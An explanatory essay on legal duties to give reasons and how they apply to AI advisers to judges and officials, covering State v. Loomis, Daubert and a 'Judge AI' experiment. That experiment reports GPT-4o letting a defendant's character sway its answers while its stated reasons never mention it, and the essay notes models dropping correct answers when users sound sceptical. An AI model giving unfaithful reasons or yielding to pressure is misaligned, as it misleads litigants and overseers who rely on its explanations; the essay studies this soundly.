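# Explainability requirements in medicine, courts and government, and how they apply to AI advisers

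## Why some institutions must give reasons

Explainability requirements are legal and professional rules that require people to state how or why they reached decisions about others. A doctor who recommends surgery, a judge who dismisses a claim and an official who refuses a licence all have some version of this obligation, which lawyers call the duty to give reasons. The duty is much older than computers, but it matters for artificial intelligence because doctors, judges and officials now take advice from software whose workings they often cannot follow, and they must still account for how they use it.

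An institution of justification is a profession or public body whose decisions count as proper only if its members back them with reasons that others can question. Medicine, the courts and government are the main examples. By contrast, an investor's purchase of shares is valid even if it was made on a hunch. Daly's *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law* traces the phrase "culture of justification" to the South African scholar Etienne Mureinik, who used it as apartheid was ending. He meant a state in which officials must justify every exercise of power and the government leads by the strength of its case, not by fear.

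An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends or predicts while a human formally decides. Suppose a man with a spinal injury claims a weekly allowance, to which people are legally entitled if they need help washing or dressing on most days. The benefits office runs his application and medical records through a model trained on past claims. The model recommends refusing the claim, with a score of 0.83. An officer with forty files on her desk looks through his papers, agrees, and signs a letter telling him that, according to his doctor's report, he can wash and dress without help. Formally, she made the decision and the model only advised her, but she would probably have approved the claim if the model had recommended approval.

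Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, finds a duty to give reasons in most legal systems (*begrundelse* in Danish, *Begründung* in German, *motivation* in French). According to the paper, an unsuccessful applicant for a social benefit usually receives standard text citing the rules, a vague statement that the information did not fit the criteria, and instructions for reapplying or appealing. The caseworker must give the legal basis for the decision but is not expected to describe what went on in her brain.

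### What a stated reason does

Having to write reasons should make decision-makers think harder. Katz and Zamir (2025) set out the expectation that judges will deliberate more and keep more closely to the law if they must write reasons and know that others will hold them to account for the result. The officer has to find something in the file that supports a refusal, which would be hard if the doctor had recorded that the man needs help every morning. But the requirement constrains decisions less when grounds for refusal are easy to find, and a thick medical file nearly always contains a line that could justify one.

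Because the officer stated grounds for the refusal, the man can dispute them. He can send a newer report, reply that the doctor saw him on a good day, or point out that he cannot put on his own shoes. If the officer had given no reasons, he would have to guess what to dispute. Contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, therefore depends heavily on stated reasons. Slosser regards the power to challenge, appeal and assess decisions against their legal basis as the citizen's real protection, and he would hold AI-supported decisions to the same standard as human ones. He concedes that the present standard is low and that fixing it in place may reinforce institutions' reluctance to go into detail.

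Reasons also spare a reviewer from doing the whole job again. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes how, in many kinds of review, American federal courts of appeals accept the trial court's findings of fact and its view of which witnesses to believe. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. A tribunal could review the benefits letter in much the same way, by checking whether the doctor's report supports a refusal under the statute. A reviewer with a hundred such letters could also notice that the office had misread the same paragraph of the statute in thirty of them.

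Giving reasons has some value apart from catching mistakes. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, treat adequate reasons as a significant part of respecting people's agency, and argue that officials compromise this ideal when their decisions incorporate predictions that no human can understand. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about slave-doctors who rush from patient to patient, prescribing without explaining or listening. The doctor of free people discusses the illness and prescribes only once the patient agrees, though both patients might get the same medicine. A form letter may not convey any respect, however, and a polite but false reason may be worse than giving no reason.

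### Reasons as commitments

Less obviously, giving a reason also constrains later decisions. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer made this argument in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and returned to it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He observes that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A physician who says that she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe one to every similar patient, though other considerations may outweigh it.

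Courts do the same, with greater consequences. In a 1957 California case, a parent whose son had suffocated under a sand pile argued that the pile was an "attractive nuisance", a hazard that a landowner should expect to lure children. The court rejected the argument by explaining why sand piles in general do not qualify, which also settled the question for every other sand pile. The effect is even broader when a court gives a reason for its reason. The US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's law against contraceptives in *Griswold v. Connecticut* because such laws restrict privacy, and lawyers could then invoke privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

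Schauer argues that because reasons are general, giving one creates a commitment. If I tell a friend that I give to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, he may fairly ask whether I will give to his own charity, which does that too. I can look for a difference between the two or say I am out of money, but the burden is now on me. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people reasonably rely on it and the giver is therefore bound, other things being equal, to follow it next time. Courts do not always keep this commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court held that private racial discrimination becomes the state's own action once courts enforce it, but the Court then declined to apply that reasoning across wills, contracts and trespass. Lawyers call such a decision unprincipled, meaning that the court did not take its own reason very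 seriously.

The officer's letter contains such a commitment. Her reason implies that applicants do not qualify if their doctors report that they can wash and dress unaided, so she and her colleagues must refuse the next such applicant or explain how his case differs. Officials can treat like cases alike only after someone has specified what makes them alike. Suppose she had written, more candidly, that she refused the claim because the model recommended it. That reason is also general, since it commits the office to refusing everyone the model recommends refusing. But applicants cannot learn from it which facts matter, and if the supplier retrains the model, the same reason will apply to a different set of people.

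A court that gives a broad reason binds itself in future cases whose facts it cannot foresee. Schauer therefore thinks that judges who explain themselves narrowly are often being careful rather than lazy.

### Explanation and justification, motives and grounds

An explanation is an account of how or why a decision came about, and a justification is an account of why it is right or permissible. In the benefits case, the explanation is roughly that the claim resembled earlier claims the office had refused, so the model gave it a high score, and a busy officer accepted the recommendation after a short look. The justification is that the statute reserves the allowance for people who need help on most days, and the medical evidence shows that this man does not. Either account can be sound when the other is not. If the score was high mainly because he had applied by telephone, and past telephone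 applicants had often failed, that would fully explain the recommendation but would not justify it.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what actually led someone to a decision. A normative reason counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it influenced the person deciding. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it for him. His wish to know explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk. The recommendation on her screen, and perhaps the forty files, led the benefits officer to refuse. The normative reason for refusal, if there is one, is in the doctor's report. If she had read the report closely and found it convincing,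 the same fact would have been both kinds of reason, but the man could not tell from the letter whether she had done so.

Lawyers disagree about which kind of reasons institutions must give. Sarid and Ben-Zvi hold that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, which they define as factors that count in favour of a conclusion and that the agency actually considered. They argue that humans are not black boxes in the relevant sense, because one can ask an official for her reasons, treat her answer as revealing them, and scrutinise the decision on that basis. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that motives are hidden in the human mind and may be quite unrelated to the decision's legal justification. They hold that the relevant reasons are the institution's, which any of its employees could reconstruct.

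Judicial practice gives Slosser and Olsen a good deal of support. Judges speak of opinions that "will not write", and Schauer takes the frequency of the phrase as a sign that judges commonly sense the right outcome before they look for legal support. Babic and colleagues point out that an appeal judge who suspects that a colleague, once a prosecutor, favours the police will still review the opinion as written. They make an exception for a judge who took a bribe, but it is hard to limit that exception to bribery. The benefits claimant, for example, could fairly complain if he learned that the officer had never opened his file, even if her letter was sound.

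Whether reasons written after a decision are useful depends on their purpose. They still let the person affected challenge the decision, give a tribunal something to test, and commit the office in later cases. But they do little to discipline an official who decided before looking for grounds, and they don't show real respect for the person affected. Babic and colleagues go further and argue that justification can replace explanation entirely, but this claim is disputed.

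### Why people cannot follow an adviser

A system is opaque when the people relying on it cannot follow how it works. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea in 2004 to describe computer simulations, which have too many steps for a person to inspect most of them. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, survey how later writers extended it to machine learning. They note that a system can be opaque to only some of its users or to everyone, and they cite Jenna Burrell's division of the sources of opacity into secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. A remedy for one of these sources can be useless against another.

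When a model can't be explained only because it is secret, disclosure solves the problem. The supplier of a benefits model may claim its design as a trade secret, or the benefits office may fear that applicants would learn to game it. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is closed to outsiders because it is proprietary, though its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. In such cases, a legislature can order publication, or a court can let an expert inspect the program in confidence.

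Publishing a model's code and statistics does not help people who lack the training to read them. A statistician might find the flaw in an afternoon, but the man with the spinal injury needs an explanation in ordinary language or an expert on his side. The officer needs enough instruction to question a recommendation. Even with an expert's help, the man may have to defer to the expert, which means accepting a claim because of who or what made it, without judging the reasons for it.

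Some reasoning is too long or too strange for any human to follow, even the supplier's own engineers. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls the first kind of model inscrutable and the second nonintuitive. An inscrutable model has more interacting parts than anyone can trace. A nonintuitive model may rest on a rule that anyone can read, such as a penalty for applying by telephone, but nobody can see why the rule should hold. Somebody has to find out why the correlation behind the telephone rule exists and whether the office may lawfully act on it, because more technical detail about the model will not answer either question.

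When a model's workings are too long to follow, one option is to replace it with a simple model. This works where the simple model performs about as well, but Babic and colleagues warn that such a model is hard to build for data such as text and images, and in some cases may not exist. A second option is a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the model's output afterwards. This account may not match what the model did. A third option is to test the model's results without explaining its workings. This is verification without understanding, which means establishing that a claim is correct through checks that do not require grasping why it is true. Doboszewski and Elder observe that scientists have long trusted instruments such as microscopes in this way, but they would trust opaque methods in their own field only where other methods provide independent checks. A benefits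 office could have officers decide a random sample of claims by hand, without seeing the model's recommendations, and then compare their decisions with the model's. This would show how often the model goes wrong, but a claimant who was turned down would still not know why.

The causes often occur together, and an office may say a system is too complex to explain when the real obstacle is a clause in its contract with the supplier. Kathleen Creel, whose work Doboszewski and Elder draw on, distinguishes three things that may be unclear: how an algorithm functions as a whole, how programmers implemented it in code, and how it ran on a particular occasion with particular hardware and data. For someone disputing a single refusal, the last is often the one that matters, since the only problem may be an out-of-date medical record among the inputs.

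### Decisions that carry no reasons

The duty to give reasons has never been universal. Courts typically forbid jurors to explain a verdict, and European human rights law has had to reconcile this with the right to a fair trial. Schauer gives a practical reason for the rule, that twelve people would struggle to agree on a common set of reasons, and a principled one, that the theory of the jury, like that of the secret ballot, normally rules out any outside evaluation of why people decided as they did. Judges also often decide without giving reasons. In the term that began in October 2006, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions after argument. When it declines to hear a case, it typically announces only that the petition is denied. A trial judge rules on an objection by saying "sustained" or "overruled", because a trial in which she explained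 every such ruling would take far too long.

Some decisions are too plain to need explaining. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on an Australian public law site, gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light, who could not reasonably demand a full explanation of the ticket. The article ties the demand for reasons to the complex, probabilistic methods that governments use to distribute benefits and burdens. When governments use these methods, citizens may worry that a link between the acknowledged facts and the official action is missing.

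The benefits refusal fits none of these exemptions well. The reason for it is not obvious, and no theory of the civil service protects an officer's motives as the secret ballot protects a voter's. The best argument for not giving reasons is that the office may have thousands of claims to process. But the man with the spinal injury has only the refusal letter, while a lawyer who loses an objection during a trial can still contest the final judgment, and a defendant whom a jury convicts without giving reasons has at least heard the evidence and had the chance to answer it.

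## Reasoned judgments and AI advice to judges

Suppose the man with the spinal injury takes the benefits office to court. Both sides send the judge written submissions, along with the medical records and a statement from the neighbour who helps him dress. The judge finds as a fact that he needs help on four mornings a week. She holds that "most days" in the statute means at least five days a week, so he loses. Her judgment sets out the finding, her reading of the statute and her answer to each argument that could have changed the result.

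His lawyer can now work out whether to appeal. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, but four days out of seven is a majority on any ordinary reading, so the legal point is promising. An appeal court would test that point and check that the evidence could support the finding, without looking into the judge's private motives.

### The duty under the European Convention

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing and does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights treats them as part of a fair hearing. The facts of *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992) show how much an appeal can depend on the reasons for a judgment.

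A military court convicted Constantinos Hadjianastassiou, a Greek air force captain, of passing missile secrets to a private company. In November 1985 a military appeal court reduced his sentence but upheld a conviction on narrower grounds. The president of the court read out a judgment that omitted the questions on which the judges had voted, so the captain could not tell exactly what they had found against him. He had five days to appeal to Greece's Court of Cassation. He filed a single page alleging that the judges had misapplied the law, and he received the full record about six weeks after the deadline. The Court of Cassation rejected his appeal as too vague because it identified no specific error. The European Court of Human Rights found that he had not had a fair trial. It held that national courts must state their grounds clearly enough for an accused person to use a right to appeal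 effectively.

The duty to give reasons is fairly modest. Judges must address the essential issues but need not answer every argument, the detail required varies with the kind of decision, and a higher court can sometimes simply endorse the lower court's reasons. The European Court of Human Rights also assesses whether a court's reasons were adequate, which is a separate question from whether they were right. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, observe that no case law yet clarifies what Article 6 requires of judges who use AI.

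Juries are an awkward exception to the duty to give reasons. The Strasbourg court addressed them in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had convicted Taxquet of murdering a politician, after a trial of eight defendants that lasted more than two months. The jurors gave their verdict by answering thirty-two yes-or-no questions. Only four concerned Taxquet, and they were worded the same way for every defendant. He could not tell which evidence had persuaded the jurors or what part they thought he had played, and Belgian law gave him no ordinary appeal.

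The court held that the Convention does not require jurors to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. The judge's directions, precise questions to the jury or a right of appeal can make this possible. In an earlier French case, the court accepted that the 768 questions a jury had answered showed well enough how it had reached its verdict. The four general questions about Taxquet did not, so the court found that Belgium had violated his right to a fair trial. According to the abstract of a law journal article, posted on the ECHR Blog (2011), some of the court's remarks may threaten unreasoned verdicts more than the ruling at first suggests.

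Jurors hear the same evidence as the defendant, and in many countries a judge directs them in open court on how to approach it. An AI program may instead draw on patterns in thousands of other cases that neither party has seen. This difference weakens any defence of opaque AI advice based on *Taxquet*, which accepted that a trial can be fair even if the jurors give no reasons. Norway had begun to have judges explain certain jury verdicts, although they had taken no part in the jury's deliberations. Sverre Jebens, one of the Strasbourg judges, doubted that their explanations would reflect what the jurors had actually thought, and much the same doubt applies when a judge writes up a program's recommendation.

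### An AI recommendation in the same case

Suppose the judge in the benefits case gives the file to a language model, which recommends dismissing the claim and offers to draft the judgment. The model gave most weight to an eight-month gap in the medical records, because many failed claims have such gaps. Neither side mentioned the gap in its submissions. The man could explain that he had moved house and was waiting for a new doctor, but he does not know that he needs to.

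The judge accepts the recommendation, then looks for grounds to support it. She writes that she preferred the office's medical expert to the neighbour, who is a friend of the claimant. The reason is respectable and the file supports it, but it played no part in the recommendation and little in her acceptance of it. The man's lawyer reads the judgment and sees only a finding about witnesses, which is hard to appeal. If he appeals anyway, the higher court will check whether the judge was entitled to prefer the expert, conclude that she was, and uphold the decision without discussing the gap in the records.

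Human judges sometimes decide on a hunch too, but AI advice could make the problem worse in two ways. First, a language model can produce a fluent opinion for either side in seconds, so a judge who uses one may never find that her opinion "will not write" and have to reconsider her decision. Second, a judge's mistaken hunch about medical records affects only the people who come before her, but the same error in a model could affect claimants in every court that uses it.

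Disclosing the recommendation would help a little. Article 6 gives the parties a right to adversarial proceedings, which generally means they can see and comment on the material before the court. If the judge had shown both sides the model's output, the man's lawyer could have argued against it, but he would still have missed the gap unless the output accurately identified what had led the model to its recommendation.

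### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known decision on whether a judge may use a score that nobody in the courtroom can explain. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

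Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with an assessment from COMPAS, the commercial risk program. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a group of other offenders, and scores him from one to ten on three kinds of risk: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

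The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use the scores. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, where his expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them, a claim Loomis had no practical way to test.

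On appeal, Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the program improperly used his sex as a factor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without dissent.

On secrecy, the court accepted that COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs. It reasoned that Loomis could still check the inputs, which came largely from public records and his own answers, and could argue that the resulting scores were wrong in his case. This protects a defendant whose file lists someone else's conviction, but does much less for one with an accurate file whose score is too high because the program gives too much weight to his age. The court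 answered the argument about individual sentencing by pointing out that the judge had other information about Loomis. It answered the argument about sex by accepting that men and women reoffend at different rates, so including sex made the scores more accurate.

The court also limited how judges may use the scores. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, judges may treat a score as one factor when deciding whether to divert an offender from prison, whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community, and on what terms. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

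The ruling also requires warnings to accompany the scores, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported. The warnings state that the company has kept its method secret, and that scores based on group data can identify high-risk groups but not particular high-risk individuals. They also state that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers designed it for correctional decisions, not sentencing.

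These limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides, partly because of a score, that a man cannot live safely in the community will normally send him to prison, which is very close to the use that the court prohibited. The requirement of independent factors also affects what the judge writes more than how she decides, because almost every sentencing file contains a serious offence or a poor record that she can cite, whether or not it would have been enough without the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's failure to understand COMPAS had been a significant problem. Northpointe had asked to file a brief, but her colleagues had refused.

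### The "Judge AI" experiment

Researchers can test whether the stated reasons for a decision match what influenced it by changing one detail of a case and seeing whether decisions change. Posner and Saran did this with a language model in *Judge AI* (2026), repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with thirty-one US federal judges and later with ninety-one law students. Each participant acted as an appeal judge at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding atrocities, and the appeal depended on whether the law required his help to have been "specifically directed" at the crimes.

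Spamann and Klöhn varied the earlier ruling that participants received and the description of the defendant. The ruling either supported the conviction or undermined it. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The ruling was legally relevant, though not binding on the participants, and the defendant's character was supposed to be irrelevant. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o twenty-five times on each of the four combinations and asked each time for a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

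The biggest difference appeared when the defendant was sympathetic and the earlier ruling supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all twenty-five runs, the students about 91% of the time, and the judges only about 40% of the time. Overall, the defendant's character had a statistically significant effect on the judges, but the earlier ruling did not.

In their reasons, 61% of the judges mentioned precedent and none mentioned sympathy. A litigant who read their opinions would have believed earlier rulings had decided the case and would have prepared an appeal on that basis. Three judges reversed the conviction while giving reasons that supported upholding it, though they had only an hour to decide.

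GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its runs, and in the main experiment precedent did affect its decisions. Its reasons were less reliable when Posner and Saran changed the instructions. They told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules to consequences and morality. It still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time, but defended the result with policy arguments. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the defendant's character affected its answers, but it never mentioned that influence in its reasons.

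Thirty-one judges and one unusual case are weak evidence about judging in general, and the researchers concede that remorse might bear on a defendant's intent. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out details that make a defendant sympathetic. Posner and Saran therefore repeated the experiment with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, though these too are now out of date. In twelve of fourteen sets of runs, the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The defendant's character made a difference in four of the eight sets in which the model read the full documents, once in the opposite direction from the judges.

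Posner and Saran take the model's resemblance to students as a sign that it judged less well than the professional judges, since few people would want students as judges. They suggest that experienced judges depart from rules when following them would produce bad results. That may be true in general, but the judges in this experiment favoured a defendant because he was likeable, which is not clearly a good reason to depart from the rules.

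Posner and Saran's worry about the future is more persuasive. Suppose engineers build an AI judge that decides exactly as human judges do. If human judges are swayed by sympathy but cite precedent in their opinions, the AI judge will do the same, and its opinions will systematically fail to explain its decisions. They doubt that a democracy could accept such a judge, although their own evidence suggests that democracies already accept human judges who behave this way.

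### What a litigant needs to know

Metikoš and Van Domselaar argue that litigants can contest AI advice only if they receive an explanation of it, and they try to settle what kind of explanation that must be. Courts already use several AI systems. Germany's OLGA sorts cases and extracts information from them. Sweden uses OxRec to predict whether inmates will reoffend. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case, but it gives users only a general description of how it works. Brazil's INACIA sorts cases by their legal merit and writes specific reasons for each classification. Litigants can contest these reasons much more easily than ADELE's general description, provided the reasons describe what led to the classification.

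What an explanation must contain depends on why people are allowed to contest a decision, and the two scholars compare four theories of fair procedure. A cost-benefit theory recommends explanations when they prevent enough harm from mistakes to justify the effort of producing them, so it might require them in a landmark case but not for traffic fines. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people have a right to win when the law is on their side, however great the burden on society. On both views an inaccurate explanation is nearly useless, because it leads the litigant to challenge a factor that hardly affected the decision.

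In the other two theories, taking part is valuable for its own sake. If the point of taking part is to respect litigants as rational people, a plausible explanation may be enough, because they can argue with it as they would with a human judge's stated reasons. The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues therefore say that demanding more of machines would be a double standard. Under a relational theory, the court must treat people as equals and listen to them, even when nothing they say could change the outcome. This makes ordinary language more important than technical accuracy in an explanation.

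Metikoš and Van Domselaar prefer the relational theory but think it needs strengthening, because a kind, clear but false explanation could leave a litigant feeling well treated while the error in his case goes uncorrected. They conclude that explanations must be faithful and concern the particular case, even if courts then have to use simpler, sometimes less accurate models.

Metikoš and Van Domselaar's best answer to the charge of a double standard is that AI repeats mistakes on a large scale, which justifies asking more of a model than of a single judge. The case for simpler models is weaker. A less accurate model would give judges more bad advice, so giving up accuracy for simplicity would be worthwhile only if litigants caught the additional errors. Metikoš and Van Domselaar acknowledge that many litigants lack the money, time or expertise to do so, and they offer no figures on how many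 errors litigants would find.

### Guidance to judges, and who signs

Court systems have mostly responded with guidance. Escott (2025) reports in *Duty to give AI reasons* that the Canadian Judicial Council compares explainability to the existing requirement that judges explain their decisions, and that Canada's Federal Court says AI should support human judgment and not replace it. In England and Wales, guidance makes judges personally responsible for anything they issue in their own names. UNESCO's guidelines go further, recommending that judges say how a system's output informed their decision and mark any text that generative AI produced, for instance with quotation marks.

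Escott goes further, arguing that a judge may use a tool's output only if she understands and can state the reasoning behind it. Taken literally, this would rule out most use of large language models in deciding cases, since even their developers can only partly explain how they reach an answer. A weaker version would require the judge to have reasons of her own that are sufficient without the tool. That requirement is easier to meet, but as *Loomis* shows, a judge can easily say she has such reasons whether or not she does.

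Another possibility is to widen the duty to state reasons. The judge could name the system and version she used, and state when she consulted it, whether it changed her initial view and how she checked the output. In the benefits case, the man's lawyer would learn a great deal if the judge wrote that she had been inclined to allow the claim until she read the recommendation. But that would be uncomfortable to write, and few people can reliably say what changed their minds.

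The wider duty has drawbacks. Judges use AI largely to save time, and documenting and checking each use would use up some of the time saved. Few judges could explain how a model works, and a long technical passage might obscure the reasons that matter to the parties. Every extra statement also gives the losing side something to appeal. In Brazil and Mexico, where the law requires fuller reasoning, litigants often appeal simply because they disagree with the reasons. The eighteenth-century English judge Lord Mansfield saw this danger when he advised a colonial governor with no legal training to decide cases without giving reasons, because his decisions would probably be right but his reasons would certainly be wrong. A short statement of whether and how the judge used AI would avoid most of these problems.

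For now, a human normally signs the decision. In a Dutch pilot, language models help judges write verdicts in criminal cases, but the verdicts remain the judges' own. Private arbitration, which settles disputes outside the courts, has moved closer to automated decisions. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases in which the parties agree to a decision based only on documents. The system evaluates the claims and drafts a reasoned award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing it.

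The parties have at least chosen this procedure, which a criminal defendant cannot do. But human review matters more here than in a court, because American judges will set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds such as corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. If the AI misreads the contract and the human arbitrator approves the draft too quickly, the losing party will usually be bound by the mistake, even if the award's reasons clearly show it.

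## How courts test experts they cannot follow

Judges relied on advice they could not follow long before language models existed. In the benefits case, the office's medical expert might base his opinion on a nerve conduction study, which measures how fast signals travel along a nerve. Neither the judge nor the lawyers can interpret the results themselves. The judge may still accept his opinion, because court procedure gives her and the parties several ways to test a witness whose reasoning they cannot follow.

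### Testing a human expert

An ordinary witness generally reports what she saw or heard, while an expert may offer an opinion, so the side calling the expert must first show that he is qualified. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, he can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. This requirement keeps a dentist from testifying about spines, but it does little to settle a serious dispute, because both sides usually find well-qualified experts.

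The expert must also disclose his work before trial. In American federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify normally hands over a report containing his opinions, the basis for them, the facts or data he considered and his fee. The other side's expert can then look for an outdated scale or a scan he ignored. Disclosure can also expose problems that a layperson can see. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, describes a lawsuit over a Houston explosion that killed three people. An expert working for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT to write large parts of his report, and it came out in the case that he had told it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

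At trial, the opposing lawyer cross-examines the expert. She is unlikely to beat him in an argument about nerves, so she asks about things a lay listener can assess. Did he examine the man himself, and for how long? How often does he testify for benefits offices? Has he ever published the opposite view? Cross-examination works partly because a witness who is under oath and wants to be hired again has something to lose. But a confident expert who is wrong may come across better than a careful one who admits doubt.

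The man's lawyer can call a surgeon of her own to testify, who will at least show the judge which steps in the reasoning can be disputed. But each side chooses its expert from many candidates, so a question on which nearly all specialists agree can look evenly balanced in court.

A judge who cannot follow the parties' experts can appoint a neutral one. During the American litigation over silicone breast implants, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not link the implants to connective tissue disease. American judges seldom use this power. The parties dislike losing control of the evidence, and a judge who cannot evaluate two experts may simply adopt the opinion of the third.

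Australian courts popularised another method, in which experts give evidence together. Lawyers call it "hot-tubbing". The experts meet beforehand and list the points on which they agree and disagree, then sit side by side while the judge takes them through the disagreements. This should discourage exaggeration, because the other experts will notice it.

An AI adviser does not fit this procedure well. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires understanding. On this view, a person who uses the system well can form an expert pair with it. A court does not have to decide whether an AI system can be an expert, but it needs someone to answer for the advice, and the person in the pair can do that under oath.

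Questioning the model directly would let a lawyer test how its opinion depends on the facts. If she asks the doctor whether he would have reached a different opinion without the eight-month gap in the medical records, she has to take his word for it. With a model, she can fill in the gap and run the case again repeatedly. But a model, unlike the doctor, has no career to protect. Language models also sometimes abandon a correct answer because the user sounds sceptical, so getting one to back down would not show that it was wrong.

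### The Daubert factors

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious limb defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. The trial court rejected their experts' evidence because the methods behind it lacked general acceptance among scientists, a test from a 1923 case about an early lie detector. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced that test. Trial judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it.

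The court suggested five factors: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Judges may add to the list or give some factors little weight. In 1999, the court extended their duty to experts who are not scientists, in a case about an engineer who examined tyres.

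A judge can apply these factors without following every step of the expert's reasoning, so they seem well suited to AI. Suppose the benefits office offers its model's score of 0.83 as evidence that the man does not qualify.

Testing transfers very well to AI models in one respect. The man's lawyer could run the model on thousands of old claims, or change one detail at a time, as Posner and Saran did with their war crimes case. No human expert would agree to that. It is harder to find the right answers to compare the model's answers with. If the model learned from the office's past refusals, testing it against other past refusals will show only that it imitates the office accurately. The test also covers only one version of the model, which the supplier may since have replaced.

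Peer review works poorly as a test of an AI model. Journals may have published the general method behind the model, but the judge can learn little from that about how well this model performs on disability claims. Suppliers often keep the details secret and evaluate their products themselves. An outside audit could partly replace peer review if the auditors had full access and the supplier could not suppress their findings.

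A known error rate is probably the most useful factor for a system that nobody can follow, but it is easy to misread. If the supplier has calibrated the score of 0.83 well, it means that the office refused about 83% of similar claims. It is not an error rate, because it doesn't measure how many of those refusals were mistakes. A model that is wrong in about 5% of cases across all claimants could be wrong in about 30% of cases for those who moved house and lost contact with their doctors. The judge needs the error rate for people like this claimant, with separate figures for wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, but there may be too few similar cases to calculate it.

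Standards are easier to supply. A forensic laboratory has written rules for handling a blood sample, and an office could write similar rules that fix its model's version, settings and input documents, and the records that staff keep. Casual use of a chatbot meets no such standard, since two officers who word the same question differently may get different answers.

General acceptance is mostly unhelpful as a test, because it is unclear whose acceptance counts. Computer scientists may accept that this type of model predicts well without knowing anything about spinal injuries, and the doctors who do know about them have never examined the model. Wide acceptance also doesn't show that a method works. American courts admitted bite-mark comparisons for decades because the dentists who made them accepted the method, but in 2009 the National Research Council reported that there was no scientific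 basis for using them to single out one person.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The Daubert factors help a judge decide which experts may testify. If two of those experts contradict each other, she still has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). He argues that a novice who cannot assess the experts' claims directly has five other sources of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

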